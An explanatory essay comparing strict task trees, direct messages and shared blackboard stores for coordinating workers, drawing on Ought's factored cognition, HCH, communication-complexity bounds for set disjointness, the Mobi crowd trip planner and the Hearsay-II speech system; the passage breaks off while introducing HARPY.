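# Blackboard systems and shared workspaces as a substitute for direct messages between workers

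## Why workers on one problem need to share findings, and three ways to do it

A shared store, or shared workspace, is a record that several workers can read and write while each does one part of a larger job. The workers may be people or running instances of an AI model. A whiteboard on a hospital ward is a shared store, and so is a wiki. Since the 1970s, AI researchers have built programs called blackboard systems around a shared store. A worker who finds something writes it where the others can look, and does not have to decide whom to tell.

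People divide a question among workers when no single worker could take in all the material. Every worker has a context limit, which is the most it can take in before it must answer. For a language model, this is a maximum length of text; for a person, it is more often the time available. Dividing the work gets around the limit, but each worker then sees only its own part, and the fact that would settle one part sometimes turns up in another.

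### Dividing the work in a strict tree

A worker that hands out sub-questions is a parent, the workers that receive them are its children, and children of the same parent are siblings. Any child can split its sub-question again and become a parent, so the workers form a tree. In a strict tree, each worker exchanges text only with its parent and its children, so siblings never exchange text directly.

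Two strands of AI safety research chose this deliberately, though for some purposes it is a defect. One is factored cognition, the study of whether people or machines can solve hard problems through small, mostly self-contained sub-questions. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, the question can have 10,100 helpers, each working for no more than 15 minutes.

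In a talk on the project, Ought (2018) described how this would work with real people. Each worker gets a workspace containing one question. The worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. A budget limits how large the tree of sub-questions below each workspace can grow. Workers pass long material as a pointer, which the recipient can open, so a question can be about a whole book without containing it. Each worker sees nothing from other workspaces except the question and the answers to its sub-questions.

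The isolation is meant to make supervision possible. If developers train an AI system only on its results, they cannot see what its reasoning was aimed at. Ought wanted people to record their thinking as many small steps, together with the information available at each step, so that a model could learn to imitate the steps and a checker could examine any one of them separately. Ought argued that no "unobserved latent state" builds up over time if each workspace has a different person and a limit of about 15 minutes. That is, nobody develops a private understanding of the problem that shapes the answers but isn't written down. This applies only to what people learn during the work, since they still bring prior knowledge. A chat between siblings would let them develop that kind of private understanding.

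The other strand is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody could build this machine, but Christiano wanted a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment" to compare with systems that could be built.

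In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Vaniver described how HCH might prove a mathematical conjecture. The top copy decides it could finish the proof given lemmas A, B and C, and passes each one down. The copy working on A asks for three smaller lemmas, and so on. Text moves up and down the pyramid, mostly when a copy starts work and when it finishes. Vaniver noticed that copies in different branches could prove the same lemma thousands of times, because it was useful in many places and the copies in one branch didn't know that another branch had already proved it. Another commenter asked about a tree with ten levels and ten queries per worker, which comes to roughly a billion workers, enough for this repetition to waste a lot of work.

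Ought's talk contains a partial remedy. Before showing a worker a workspace, the system checks whether some earlier worker faced an identical one, and if so reuses what that worker did. This saves repeated effort. It does nothing for a worker who never thought to ask the question in the first place, and that second case seems to me the more worrying one, since

 nothing in the tree's record shows that it has happened.

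### Six workers and one laboratory notice

Suppose a hospital's recorded infections rose by 30 percent over a year, and a parent asks six workers to find out why. The first reads the laboratory's notices, and the second tabulates infections by ward and month. The third compares infections with staffing rosters, and the fourth compares them with cleaning records. The fifth checks whether patients were older or sicker on admission, and the sixth checks whether the national reporting rules changed.

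The worker reading the laboratory notices finds that a more sensitive test for infection came into use in March. It picks up infections that the old test missed, so the recorded number can rise even if patients are no sicker. If the old test caught 70 of every 100 true infections and the new one catches 91, the change of test alone would account for the whole 30 percent rise.

Three sibling workers need this fact. The worker with the ward table sees a jump in every ward from March and starts looking for something that spread through the whole building. The staffing worker finds a shortage of nurses that spring, and the cleaning worker finds a new contractor. Both causes are plausible and fit the timing. All three workers are reasoning sensibly from what they can see, but they are likely to send the parent wrong answers.

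### Up and down, across, or through a store

In a strict tree, the fact can reach the other workers only through the parent. The laboratory worker mentions the new test in its answer, and the parent has to notice that the test undercuts three of the other five answers. By then, those three workers may well have finished. The parent can ask three new sub-questions with the fact written into each, repeating the work, or it can run the laboratory question before the others, which requires guessing in advance that it matters.

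Distance makes this worse. Suppose the fact and the worker who needs it sit three levels down in different branches that meet only at the top. Each of the five workers in between must judge the fact worth passing on. If each independently passes it on 90 percent of the time, it arrives 59 percent of the time. The advantage of this route is that a reviewer knows where to look, because everything a worker learns from the others comes through its parent or children.

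Direct messages are quicker. The laboratory worker writes to the three siblings, and they correct course while still working. But the laboratory worker has to know that the siblings exist and what they are doing. This gets harder as the group grows, because six workers make 15 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. *The OPUS Pipeline* (Rose, 1996) describes a similar problem in the original system for processing Hubble Space Telescope data. A controller had to know where to send every message, and if a receiving program died, control of the entire system became ambiguous. Rose quotes the computer scientist Penny Nii, who points out that a message needs a recipient, but the sender often does not know who that is, or the recipient no longer exists.

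Messages also make review harder. If the cleaning worker drops its theory about the contractor because of a note from the laboratory worker, the parent receives an answer without having seen the main reason for it. Software can log the messages, but someone still has to reconstruct the reason from them.

With a shared store, the laboratory worker writes one entry recording that a more sensitive test was in use from March, with a reference to the notice, and doesn't need to know who will want it. The staffing worker reads the entry before doing its comparison, and a seventh worker who joins the next day can read it too. Corkill, in *Blackboard Systems* (1991), also argues for keeping entries because a contribution may look irrelevant to everyone when it is posted, and someone may see its value only much later, once progress on other parts of the problem provides the context. A message sent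 on the first day only to workers who seemed interested then would not reach a worker who turned out to need it later.

A store saves the sender from having to find the reader, as a message requires, but the reader now has to find the entry. The laboratory worker has no assurance that the staffing worker ever looked.

Current AI products mix the routes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for a feature of its coding tool, describes subagents that return their results to the session that called them, which is the parent's route. Subagents with names can also message each other. The document also describes "agent teams", which are experimental and off by default. Team members write directly to one another's mailboxes and share a task list. The list is a narrow shared store whose entries are jobs marked as pending, in progress or completed, so workers would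 more naturally send a finding like the March test by message.

### What people do without any of this

In a real hospital, the news might instead have spread when someone from the laboratory mentioned the new test to a ward nurse in the lunch queue. This is informal communication, which means unplanned exchange outside the channels an organisation prescribes. It can bring a fact to someone who did not know to ask for it, but it is hard to review because it usually leaves no record of who knew about the test or when they learned of it.

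Some of that talk is more about organizing the work than about findings. The essay *Taking CSCW seriously*, on the field of computer-supported cooperative work, describes how Anselm Strauss and Barney Glaser studied what keeps hospitals running. They and others used the term "articulation work" for dividing, allocating and coordinating tasks among people who depend on each other. If a shared store held only findings, workers would have to do this coordinating somewhere else.

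### Four terms for working through a common record

A blackboard system is a program in which specialists cooperate only by reading and changing a structured shared store, while a scheduler chooses which one acts next. Each specialist, called a knowledge source, consists of a triggering condition and an action. Corkill compares the design to a group of experts seated beside a large blackboard, each watching for a chance to add something that may allow another expert to contribute. He does not count a few subsystems that share a database as a blackboard system unless they interact closely and have a separate control mechanism. The first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech understanding program. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) dates it to between 1971 and 1976.

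The design has come back with language models. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a system whose agents communicate solely through a blackboard. They removed the agents' usual separate memory because the board already holds everything the agents have written. But the board also has private spaces, where agents that contradict each other can argue before each writes a new message for everyone.

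A wiki is a group of web pages that its readers can change. Ward Cunningham put the first one online on 25 March 1995 so that fellow programmers could write about their techniques and refine them (The 1995 Blog, *Saluting the unassuming wiki 20 years after its launch*, 2015). He took the name from "wiki-wiki" to avoid calling the site "quick-web" (University of Bremen, *Wiki Wiki Web*). A wiki needs no scheduler because people edit whenever they want.

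A shared scratchpad, one document in which everyone on a task keeps working notes, is looser still. The scratchpad in Ought's tree belonged to a single worker, but Ought also tested a shared workspace, though it had perhaps the best reasons to use a strict tree. *Progress update* (2018) describes Ought's app Relay, in which participants took turns on a single workspace, and Mosaic, its app for trees of questions. Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments that year, split evenly between the two apps.

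All three kinds of store can make use of stigmergy. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) defines it as a mechanism in which work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or another, without direct interaction between them. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a nest. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau) describes how a termite comes upon a particular arrangement of the nest and adds to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next termite. A half-finished table on a wiki page can prompt some readers to add to it in much the same way.

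A weakness of this mechanism is that a trace prompts work even when it is misleading. Theraulaz and Bonabeau give the example of a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, where the end of each stage cues the next. An experimenter made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The hole resembled the one that normally starts construction, and the wasp, after inspecting the damage several times, built a second funnel on top of the first. Similarly, if the laboratory worker had written "May" instead of "March", three sibling workers could have relied on the wrong month.

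### The question for a shared store

The strict tree leaves a record that a stranger can check one workspace at a time, but it left three workers without the fact they needed. Talking in the lunch queue might have given all three that fact, but it would have left no record.

A shared store is meant to provide both. It succeeds if it carries what informal talk carries, including the things nobody thought to ask for, and if someone can check its record. Checking the record is harder than it looks. To check a workspace in Ought's tree, a reviewer needs the question and the answers that came back from below. With a shared store, a reviewer checking the staffing worker's answer also needs to know whether the entry about the March test was there when the worker answered, and whether the worker had read it.

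## Deciding whether a shared store is worth its cost

A shared store makes work for everyone who writes in it, searches it or reviews it. On some jobs that work is wasted, because no worker needs anything another worker finds. The parent can often tell this from the sub-questions before anyone starts.

### Which answers depend on which

Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, describe coordination as managing dependencies among activities. The parent can therefore decide whether to use a shared store by listing which sub-questions depend on each other's results and considering whether it could have written the whole list in advance. If the list is empty, the workers should stay isolated. If it is short and complete, the parent can pass the results along itself or tell the workers whom to message. A store is better when the list is long or the parent has good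 reason to think dependencies are missing.

A table is a convenient way to make the list. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, put design tasks into a matrix that records their sequence and technical relationships, then analysed it to find alternative sequences. For the six hospital workers, the table has 30 cells to consider, since each worker might need something from each of the other five. The parent would mark two of them straight away, because the staffing and cleaning workers both need the table of infections by ward and month to compare with their own records. Neither need requires a shared store, since the parent can run the ward question first and include the result in the other two sub-questions.

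The parent would probably have left blank the three cells that caused the damage, because it had no reason to think the ward, staffing and cleaning answers depended on the laboratory's notices unless it already suspected a change of test.

Once the dependencies are known, it is easy to work out who should talk to whom. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, which borrows its notation from Cataldo and colleagues, uses two tables of ones and zeros. Table D shows which tasks depend on which, and table A shows which person has which task. The product A × D × Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, counts the dependencies between each pair of people's tasks. "Congruence" is the share of required links that also appear in the group's actual communication. The hospital job has five required links, the two that the parent foresaw and the three from the laboratory. If the workers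 communicate only along the first two, congruence is 40 percent. Calculating this requires knowing about all five links, and during the job the parent knew of only two, so it would have calculated 100 percent.

Gaps like this seem to be common, at least in software. *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006) used archived records from a large development project to compute who needed to coordinate with whom. The requirements were "highly volatile" and often crossed team boundaries. A list made at the start would soon have gone out of date, and a rule that people message only their own team would have missed some links. Informal contact doesn't solve the problem either. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013) point out that direct interaction relies on project members to identify the relevant dependencies, which they call a constant challenge in software development.

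In some jobs, the workers have nothing useful to share. If a parent asks 20 workers to summarise 20 unrelated contracts, a store would give them extra reading and expose all of them to any one worker's mistake. Isolation is also useful when a parent gives several workers the same question as a check, because their agreement means much less if they have read each other's answers.

### The arithmetic for twenty workers

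Suppose 20 workers each write ten entries of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 200 entries and 20,000 tokens. They could send each entry to every other worker or write it once to a shared store.

| | Messages to everyone | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 190 pairs of workers | 20, one for each worker |
| Sends or writes | 3,800 | 200 |
| Tokens read, if everyone reads everything once | 380,000 | 400,000 |

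The store has a large advantage on the first two rows. Each message has 19 recipients, so 200 entries require 3,800 sends, while a store needs only 200 writes. Software can copy a message to a mailing list, so the sends take little effort, but the recipients still have to read them. On the third row the store has no advantage. Its figure is slightly higher only because it counts workers reading their own entries.

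Rereading the store greatly increases the number of tokens workers read. Suppose each worker rereads the whole store after every entry it writes, to see what has changed. If the workers write at the same pace, the store holds 2,000 tokens after everyone's first entry, 4,000 after the second, and 20,000 after the tenth. Each worker then reads 110,000 tokens in all, and the group reads about two million. Reading only new entries would bring the group's total back to 400,000, but a worker that doesn't retain what it read before has to reread the old entries at each step.

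The total amount of reading also grows faster than the number of workers. Going from 20 workers to 40 doubles both the entries and the readers, so one full reading by everyone takes 1.6 million tokens instead of 400,000. With 200 workers, each would have 200,000 tokens to read. If everyone reads the whole store, workers can run into the same context limit that led the parent to divide the job.

A shared store saves reading only if workers select which entries to open. Suppose each entry has a ten-token title, and a worker scans all 200 titles and opens the 15 entries that look useful. It reads 3,500 tokens, and the whole group reads 70,000. This assumes that workers can pick the right 15 entries from the titles, which is a separate problem.

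Well-aimed messages would use even fewer tokens. If every sender knew exactly who needed each entry, delivering the same 15 entries per worker would take 300 sends and 30,000 tokens of reading. Messages therefore work better when the list of dependencies is short and known. Without such a list, senders have to find out what their siblings are doing. If each sender reads a 100-token description of every sibling's task, the group reads 38,000 tokens of descriptions, almost as many as the 40,000 tokens of titles read by the store's users. When needs change during the work, the reader can usually judge relevance better than the writer, because it knows what it is currently stuck on.

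The parent could decide which entries each worker needs. It would receive 200 entries, read 20,000 tokens, and pass on the 300 useful copies, for a total of 500 sends. This takes relatively few tokens, but the parent would have to understand all 20 tasks well enough to see who needs what, and the hospital's parent did not manage that with six.

### A problem where a common board provably saves bits

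All these figures depend on invented patterns of reading and writing, and cleverer workers might do better with either a board or direct messages. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies the minimum number of bits that parties must exchange to solve a problem divided among them, whatever method they use. For set disjointness, a much-studied problem, that minimum depends heavily on whether the parties share a board.

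In set disjointness, k parties each hold a subset of the same n items and want to know whether any item is in all k subsets. For example, 16 people want to find a meeting time in a calendar of 1,000 half-hour slots. Each person's subset is the slots when they are free, and the group wants to know whether all 16 are free in any slot.

Braverman, Ellen and colleagues (2013), in *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model*, proved that private messages require nk bits, up to a constant factor. Here nk is 16,000. If everyone sent their whole calendar to one organiser, that would also take nk bits, so no scheme can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The theorem covers players who talk only to a coordinator, much as siblings in a strict tree talk only to their parent. It also requires k to be at least of the order of log n, which is about 10 for 1,000 slots.

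For players who message each other directly, that theorem alone gives a bound of only nk/log k. Rosén and Urrutia (2019), in *A New Approach to Multi-Party Peer-to-Peer Communication Complexity*, proved the full nk bound for direct messages as well. Their proof requires n to be at least of the order of k.

Braverman and Oshman (2015) proved in *The Communication Complexity of Number-In-Hand Set Disjointness with No Promise* that a board everyone can see reduces the communication needed to the order of n log k + k. With base-2 logarithms, this is 1,000 × 4 + 16, or 4,016, about a quarter of 16,000. Kazemi and Jog (2026) have since proved the n log k lower bound more simply in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*.

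The saving comes from recording each busy slot only once. To be sure that no slot works, the group needs just one busy person for each slot. People take turns writing down the slots when they are busy, leaving out any already on the board, so a slot that 15 people can't make is written once instead of 15 times. If a slot is still missing after everyone has had a turn, all 16 are free then. Naming one slot out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so this simple method uses about 10,000 bits.

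Braverman and Oshman reduce the number of bits further by having people write in batches. If no slot suits everyone, someone must be busy in at least a sixteenth of the slots not yet on the board, or 63 slots at the start. Anyone who can't add that many new slots passes, using one bit. The first person who can add that many writes them as a single coded set, which takes about 5.4 bits per slot instead of 10. The group then starts a new cycle with the remaining slots. Once fewer than 256 (k²) are left, everyone writes out their remaining busy slots. If everyone passes for a whole cycle, some slot suits them all. Braverman and Oshman's formulas give a total of roughly 7,000 bits for this example. No method can do better than the order of n log k, because the board has to identify one busy person for each slot, and identifying one person among 16 takes 4 bits.

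A coordinator with private channels could try to do the same thing by asking people about a slot one at a time and stopping at the first who is busy. Braverman, Ellen and colleagues note that the coordinator itself then learns only about n log k bits. However, each person it asks can infer that everybody before them was free. That is roughly one bit of information, and the coordinator has to deliver it to each person separately.

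The proof mixes easy and hard slots to show that this cost is unavoidable. In the easy slots, each person is busy with probability one half, so the coordinator quickly finds someone who is busy. In the hard slots, exactly one person out of 16 is busy. If everyone knew which slots were hard, they could report on those compactly. But telling them separately takes on the order of n bits for each of k people, which brings the total back to nk, whereas one notice on a board would reach them all.

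A board saves the most work when many workers could supply the same fact but only one needs to, as with the repeated lemmas in HCH.

This result depends on leaving reading out of the count. Braverman and Oshman, in *On Information Complexity in the Broadcast Model*, define the board as one that all players "can read for free". If all 16 people read the 4,016 bits on the board, they would read about 64,000 bits between them, whereas each of the 16,000 bits of private messages has only one reader. If reading and writing counted equally, the board would therefore require more total communication here, even though it needs much less writing. The same problem arose with the 20 workers and their 400,000 tokens.

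The saving also depends on people taking turns. *A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness*, by Braverman and Oshman, covers the case where everyone writes at once in each round and then sees what the others wrote. With k people and R rounds, the total communication is about n × k^(1/R), leaving out smaller factors. For 16 people, the multiplier on n is 16 with one round, 4 with two and 2 with four. With a single round, the board saves essentially nothing over private messages, because nobody sees anyone else's entries before writing. Much the same is true of workers who post their findings only when they have finished. To get the saving, they have to keep going back to the store, and the arithmetic for 20 workers shows how much overhead that can add.

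Both bounds also come from cases in which the players' sets are closely related. Roth (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Multiparty Set Disjointness Under Product Distributions*, studied statistically independent sets and found that the board and the coordinator then need the same amount of communication, apart from logarithmic factors. This probably isn't a serious objection to using a store, since workers on a real job are all investigating the same hospital and usually hold related material. But nobody should expect a fourfold saving from every divided problem.

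### Planning a trip in one workspace

Set disjointness splits into slots that the group can settle separately, but in many jobs the parts constrain each other. Zhang, Law and colleagues (2012) studied one such job, planning a day trip, in *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints*. A traveller might want to spend at least two hours in parks, have coffee right after lunch, and finish by nine in the evening. A longer museum visit leaves less time for everything else, and moving lunch across town changes the journeys before and after it.

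If a parent gave the morning to one worker and the afternoon to another, it would be unclear who was responsible for the two hours in parks. The parent could set a quota for each half of the day, but would then be doing much of the planning before seeing anyone's ideas. Zhang and colleagues argue that tasks like this don't suit the divide-and-conquer approach of most crowdsourcing systems. Nobody knows in advance which contributions the plan will need, because that depends on what is already in it. By the dependency test, a shared store clearly suits this task.

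Their system, Mobi, puts the whole plan in one shared workspace. One side shows a list of everybody's ideas, and the other shows the current itinerary with a map. Anyone can add, edit, reorder or remove activities at any time, and the program recalculates the travel times. Travellers can state some wishes as numerical limits on categories they name themselves, such as "cool artsy things". Workers label each activity with its categories, so the program can check the limits without interpreting the names. When the plan breaks a limit, Mobi adds a to-do item at the top of the list of ideas that describes the problem and suggests a remedy.

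Zhang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to plan trips in eight American cities, and paid 15 cents per task. The New York plan took 17 workers and 64 tasks, and cost $9.60. The final itinerary had 11 activities, suggested by six different people. The workers used one another's entries. Across the trips, 72 percent of the edits to existing ideas were to ideas that somebody else had suggested.

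The experiment compared two versions of the shared workspace, one that displayed the to-do items and one that hid them. With the items displayed, the crowd needed an average of 16.5 tasks to first meet all the traveller's numerical limits. With the items hidden, it needed an average of at least 39.5, a lower bound because some of those plans never met all the limits. In the Chicago plan without to-do items, a worker broke a limit that the plan had already met, and it stayed broken for a long time. Everyone could see the plan, but apparently that wasn't enough for people to notice the problem.

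Neither group worked on separate pieces, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a shared workspace helps compared with dividing up the trip. The case for sharing rests on Zhang and colleagues' good argument about constraints and on the fact that all eight plans made with to-do items met their numerical limits. A direct test would give the same trips to a crowd whose members each plan a separate piece, which would be easier to run with language models as the workers. Mobi's workspace was also small enough to read easily. The New York one held only 35 suggested activities, so a newcomer could look through all of it for a 15-cent task, which would be much harder with thousands of entries.

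In a second study, ten people used Mobi for trips they were really planning. All ten said the itinerary met most or all of their requirements, though one complained that there was "far far far too much packed into a single day". Nobody had told the crowd to leave free time. As a trial, Zhang and colleagues entered feedback from two of the travellers as new to-do items, one for a less crowded day and the other for a plan that stayed in midtown. Within a few more tasks, workers had removed the offending activities, moved meals to reasonable hours and replaced a concert downtown with a Broadway show.

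## Laying out the store, with Hearsay-II as the worked case

Once a parent has chosen a shared store, it must decide what each entry contains and where it goes. Hearsay-II is a useful case because its builders tried more than one layout and reported what went wrong. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, in a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 1971 to 1976 to make computers understand connected speech. The group built a smaller system first and started on Hearsay-II in 1973. Hearsay-II let a user search a collection of abstracts of AI papers by asking aloud, for example, "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?"

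*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) gives the example of a listener who can't tell "till" from "tell" or "brings" from "rings", and so has four readings of one short phrase, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". Knowledge of the vocabulary, the grammar and the subject can narrow the choice, but each kind is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Hearsay-II's builders therefore wanted many specialist programs that could correct one another's guesses.

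### What the blackboard held

The blackboard had a series of levels. A low level held segments, which are short stretches of sound labelled by type, such as silence or a hiss. The levels above it held, in ascending order, syllables, words, sequences of words that might belong together, and phrases that the grammar allowed.

Each entry was a hypothesis about one stretch of the recording. It had a level, a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. One entry in the example below was the word "Feigenbaum" from 0.72 to 1.50 seconds, with a rating of 80. Links connected each hypothesis to the ones it was based on, so a phrase was linked to its words, and a word to its sounds.

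Hypotheses had the same form at every level, so one set of tools could search, display and change all of them. Each entry's level and times also served as its address, so a specialist could retrieve every word proposed for a given half-second of speech without specifying which programs had proposed them.

Each specialist, or knowledge source, had a condition and an action. The condition specified the kinds of change that triggered it, such as the addition of a new syllable. When such a change occurred, the system ran the condition, which looked for a suitable pattern around the new entry. If it found one, the system added the specialist's action to the scheduler's queue.

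Erman and Lesser (1975), in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, required that no knowledge source contain information about which others existed, or how many. This made experiments easier, because a researcher could add or remove one knowledge source without rewriting the rest. The group wrote about 40 of them in three years, each the work of one or two people.

### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

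Erman and colleagues follow the system through this question, which took 2.25 seconds to say. One specialist divided the sound into segments and posted them. New segments met the condition of the syllable specialist, which posted several competing syllables for each position. New syllables met the condition of the word specialist, which looked up the dictionary words containing each one and posted 90 of them. These included only four of the six spoken words ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"), and the other 86 were wrong.

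The syllable specialist posted syllables without calling the word specialist, and any program with a matching condition could respond. The group later replaced both specialists with a single program that was faster and more accurate.

The next specialist looked for words that could follow one another in both time and grammar. It posted four fragments:

| Fragment | Rating | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
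| "are", at the start of the sentence | 97 | Yes |
| "and Feldman", at the end | 90 | Yes |
| "eight" | 85 | No |
| "Shaw and Marvin" | 75 | No |

A parser confirmed that all four could occur in some legal sentence and posted them as phrases. The system then tried to extend the phrases. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and a verification specialist compared them with the sound and rejected 277. Of the rest, "Reddy" had the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", got 65. The blackboard now held both "are Reddy" and "are any".

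The scheduler then moved to the end of the sentence. The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman", of which 24 survived, and "Feigenbaum" had the highest rating. The system worked backwards from "Feigenbaum and Feldman", trying "about", "cite", "not" and "by" as the preceding word. "By" had been on the blackboard since the first pass, and the phrase starting with it was rated slightly higher than the others.

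The verification specialist had put "any" on the blackboard while extending "are", and it found the word there when it looked for one to precede "by". The specialist that joins phrases added "any" to the front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". Because "any" was also the last word of "are any", the specialist then merged the two phrases into a complete sentence.

The work from the end needed a piece that had already been entered during the work forwards from the start, although no program had sent it there. Corkill argues for keeping entries that look unimportant when they arrive, and "any", which had lost to "Reddy" by 20 points, is a good example. Mergers like this occurred in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80 percent of the mergers produced a correct phrase.

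After Hearsay-II formed its first complete sentence, it set aside several dozen rivals that seemed unable to beat it and spent a dozen more steps on others, including "are Reddy cited by any". None produced a better one, so the system accepted the first and translated it into a request to narrow the current list of papers to the two authors named in the sentence.

Other groups in the DARPA programme preferred direct communication. In HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), built by the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, specialists called each other and passed along whatever data the caller considered relevant. Designers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) thought that purely indirect communication would waste "a large potential for mutual guidance". The objection is fair, since a program that has exact information about what another one needs can give it more specific help. The results don't show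 which approach is better. HWIM misunderstood 56 percent of its test sentences, but its task was different from Hearsay-II's and had a much looser grammar, and SRI ran its system only with a simulated word recogniser.

### How much to put in one entry

Single words were too small for Hearsay-II to judge reliably. At any point in a recording, it had about 20 wrong candidates along with the right word, which ranked between fourth and fifth on average. Two or three words that fitted together gave the system much more to check, so their ratings were more reliable. It therefore built fragments such as "and Feldman" before starting the computationally intensive search for whole sentences.

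Very small entries also created a lot of work. In the January 1976 version, specialists checked a proposed word by building a detailed structure of syllables and sounds on the blackboard, one piece at a time. Erman and Lesser (1978), in *Hearsay-II*, report that checking one word took between ten and a hundred runs of a specialist. The September 1976 version checked a word in one run and posted the result.

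The system also couldn't treat a group of linked entries as a unit. One specialist might be waiting to check a word in a phrase while another was waiting to extend the same phrase. The blackboard didn't make it easy to see that both jobs concerned the same candidate sentence, so the scheduler had trouble judging how much either job mattered.

Hearsay-II could predict hundreds of words that might follow "are", and the verification specialist would reject nearly all of them. Because creating a hypothesis took a lot of computation, the builders attached the whole list of predictions to the phrase as one item and created separate entries only for the words that passed verification.

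A reasonable rule is that an entry should be the smallest claim that another worker could use or dispute without having to look up missing information. In the hospital example, "a more sensitive test came into use in March" is the right size. "The test changed" is too small because it leaves out when. A ten-page summary of the laboratory's notices is too large because a worker who disputes one sentence can't link an objection to that sentence.

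### Levels, topics and rival hypotheses

Hearsay-II's levels came from the structure of speech, in which phrases contain words and words contain syllables. Erman and Lesser's 1975 paper also treats the levels as a rough plan for solving the problem, with each level as a stage. Most specialists had to understand only one or two levels. The parser, for example, needed the words but not the segments.

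Many problems don't have an ordered set of levels like Hearsay-II's. When Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth and their colleagues adapted the design to planning, they divided the blackboard into five areas, each for a different kind of decision. One area held the plan, and another held decisions about where to direct effort. Workers planning a day of errands need to distinguish "go to the bank first" from "work out the route before the timetable", even though both concern the same morning.

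Hearsay-II kept rival hypotheses, which were incompatible readings of the same stretch of sound, on the blackboard together. If it had instead committed to the best guess, it would have had to go back and redo the work if that guess failed. For example, if the blackboard had allowed only one word after "are", "Reddy" would have displaced "any", and the system would have had to find "any" again.

The September 1976 version also never deleted a hypothesis. To revise one, a specialist added a new entry and left the old one in place. Erman and Lesser mention this as a side effect, but it would help a reviewer see what the system had considered before it settled on an answer.

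When rival hypotheses are stored together, the system still has to choose between them. Hearsay-II's builders had hoped to write specialists for particular disputes, such as whether a speaker had said "sit" or "split", but never did. The ratings were also a weak basis for comparison, because Hearsay-II used improvised rules to combine scores from different specialists. HWIM's builders measured how often each specialist's ratings had been right on test data and combined the ratings with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If six hospital workers each write "80 percent sure", their ratings are also hard to compare, and there is usually no record of past guesses to calibrate them with.

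### What each specialist kept to itself

Under the general scheme, every step of reasoning would read hypotheses from the blackboard and write new ones back. This worked well for communication between specialists but poorly for each specialist's internal work. Erman and colleagues report that attempts to force this internal work onto the blackboard "either failed completely or caused intolerable performance degradation".

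The parser is the clearest case. Early versions kept their partial analyses of each sentence on the blackboard. Later versions used a private data structure designed for parsing and were about a hundred times faster. The early versions were slower because each general-purpose blackboard entry carried times, ratings and links that other specialists might need, even though no other program would ever read the parser's partial analyses.

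Other specialists also kept private material. The word specialist kept candidates it had found but not posted, in case the search stalled and the system needed more. The specialist that built fragments used a table of about a million yes-or-no values, one for each ordered pair of words in the vocabulary.

Changing a shared entry took 12 times as much processing as reading one, because the system had to check with every change whether any specialist was waiting for it. But specialists read the blackboard 29 times as often as they changed it, and this checking took up only about 4 percent of the processing in a run. The overhead was reasonable for results that other specialists used.

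By the end, the blackboard had four main uses. It stored important intermediate results so that specialists didn't have to recompute them, and it carried information between specialists. The scheduler used it to compare possible next steps, and the researchers used it to observe the system and find faults. Hiding the parser's internal steps made the last use a little harder, but the researchers could rerun the parser on the same recording as often as they liked. A parent usually can't do that with a person, so a worker's private notes may be the only evidence of how it reached an entry.

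### How well it worked

The first complete version of Hearsay-II, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September, the group had built an almost entirely new set of specialists on the same framework.

By the end of 1976, Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. The group tested it on 23 new sentences from one speaker, who had first recorded 20 to 30 training sentences. It got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of the test sentences. In 9 percent it made a semantic error, which means it produced a different database request from the one the speaker had made. DARPA had asked for less than 10 percent semantic error, but for many speakers.

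The nine percent error rate represents two sentences out of 23, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 28 percent. Performance also depended on the task. Semantic error was 26 percent in another test, where the grammar allowed more words at each point.

The improvement over January is too large to be an accident of the sample, but the layout doesn't explain all of it. The new version kept more work private and posted simpler structures, but it also processed the lower levels in a fixed order and gained the specialist that built fragments, which Erman and Lesser say contributed significantly to its success. The two versions do show that a blackboard can have sensible levels, links and triggers and still give wrong answers almost every time.

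### HARPY and the case for having no blackboard

Another Carnegie Mellon system, HARPY, used the same vocabulary and grammar without a blackboard. A program turned the grammar into a network of words, then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and adjusted these for how neighbouring words run together. The final network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to build. Every path from its start to its end represented a legal sentence in one possible pronunciation.

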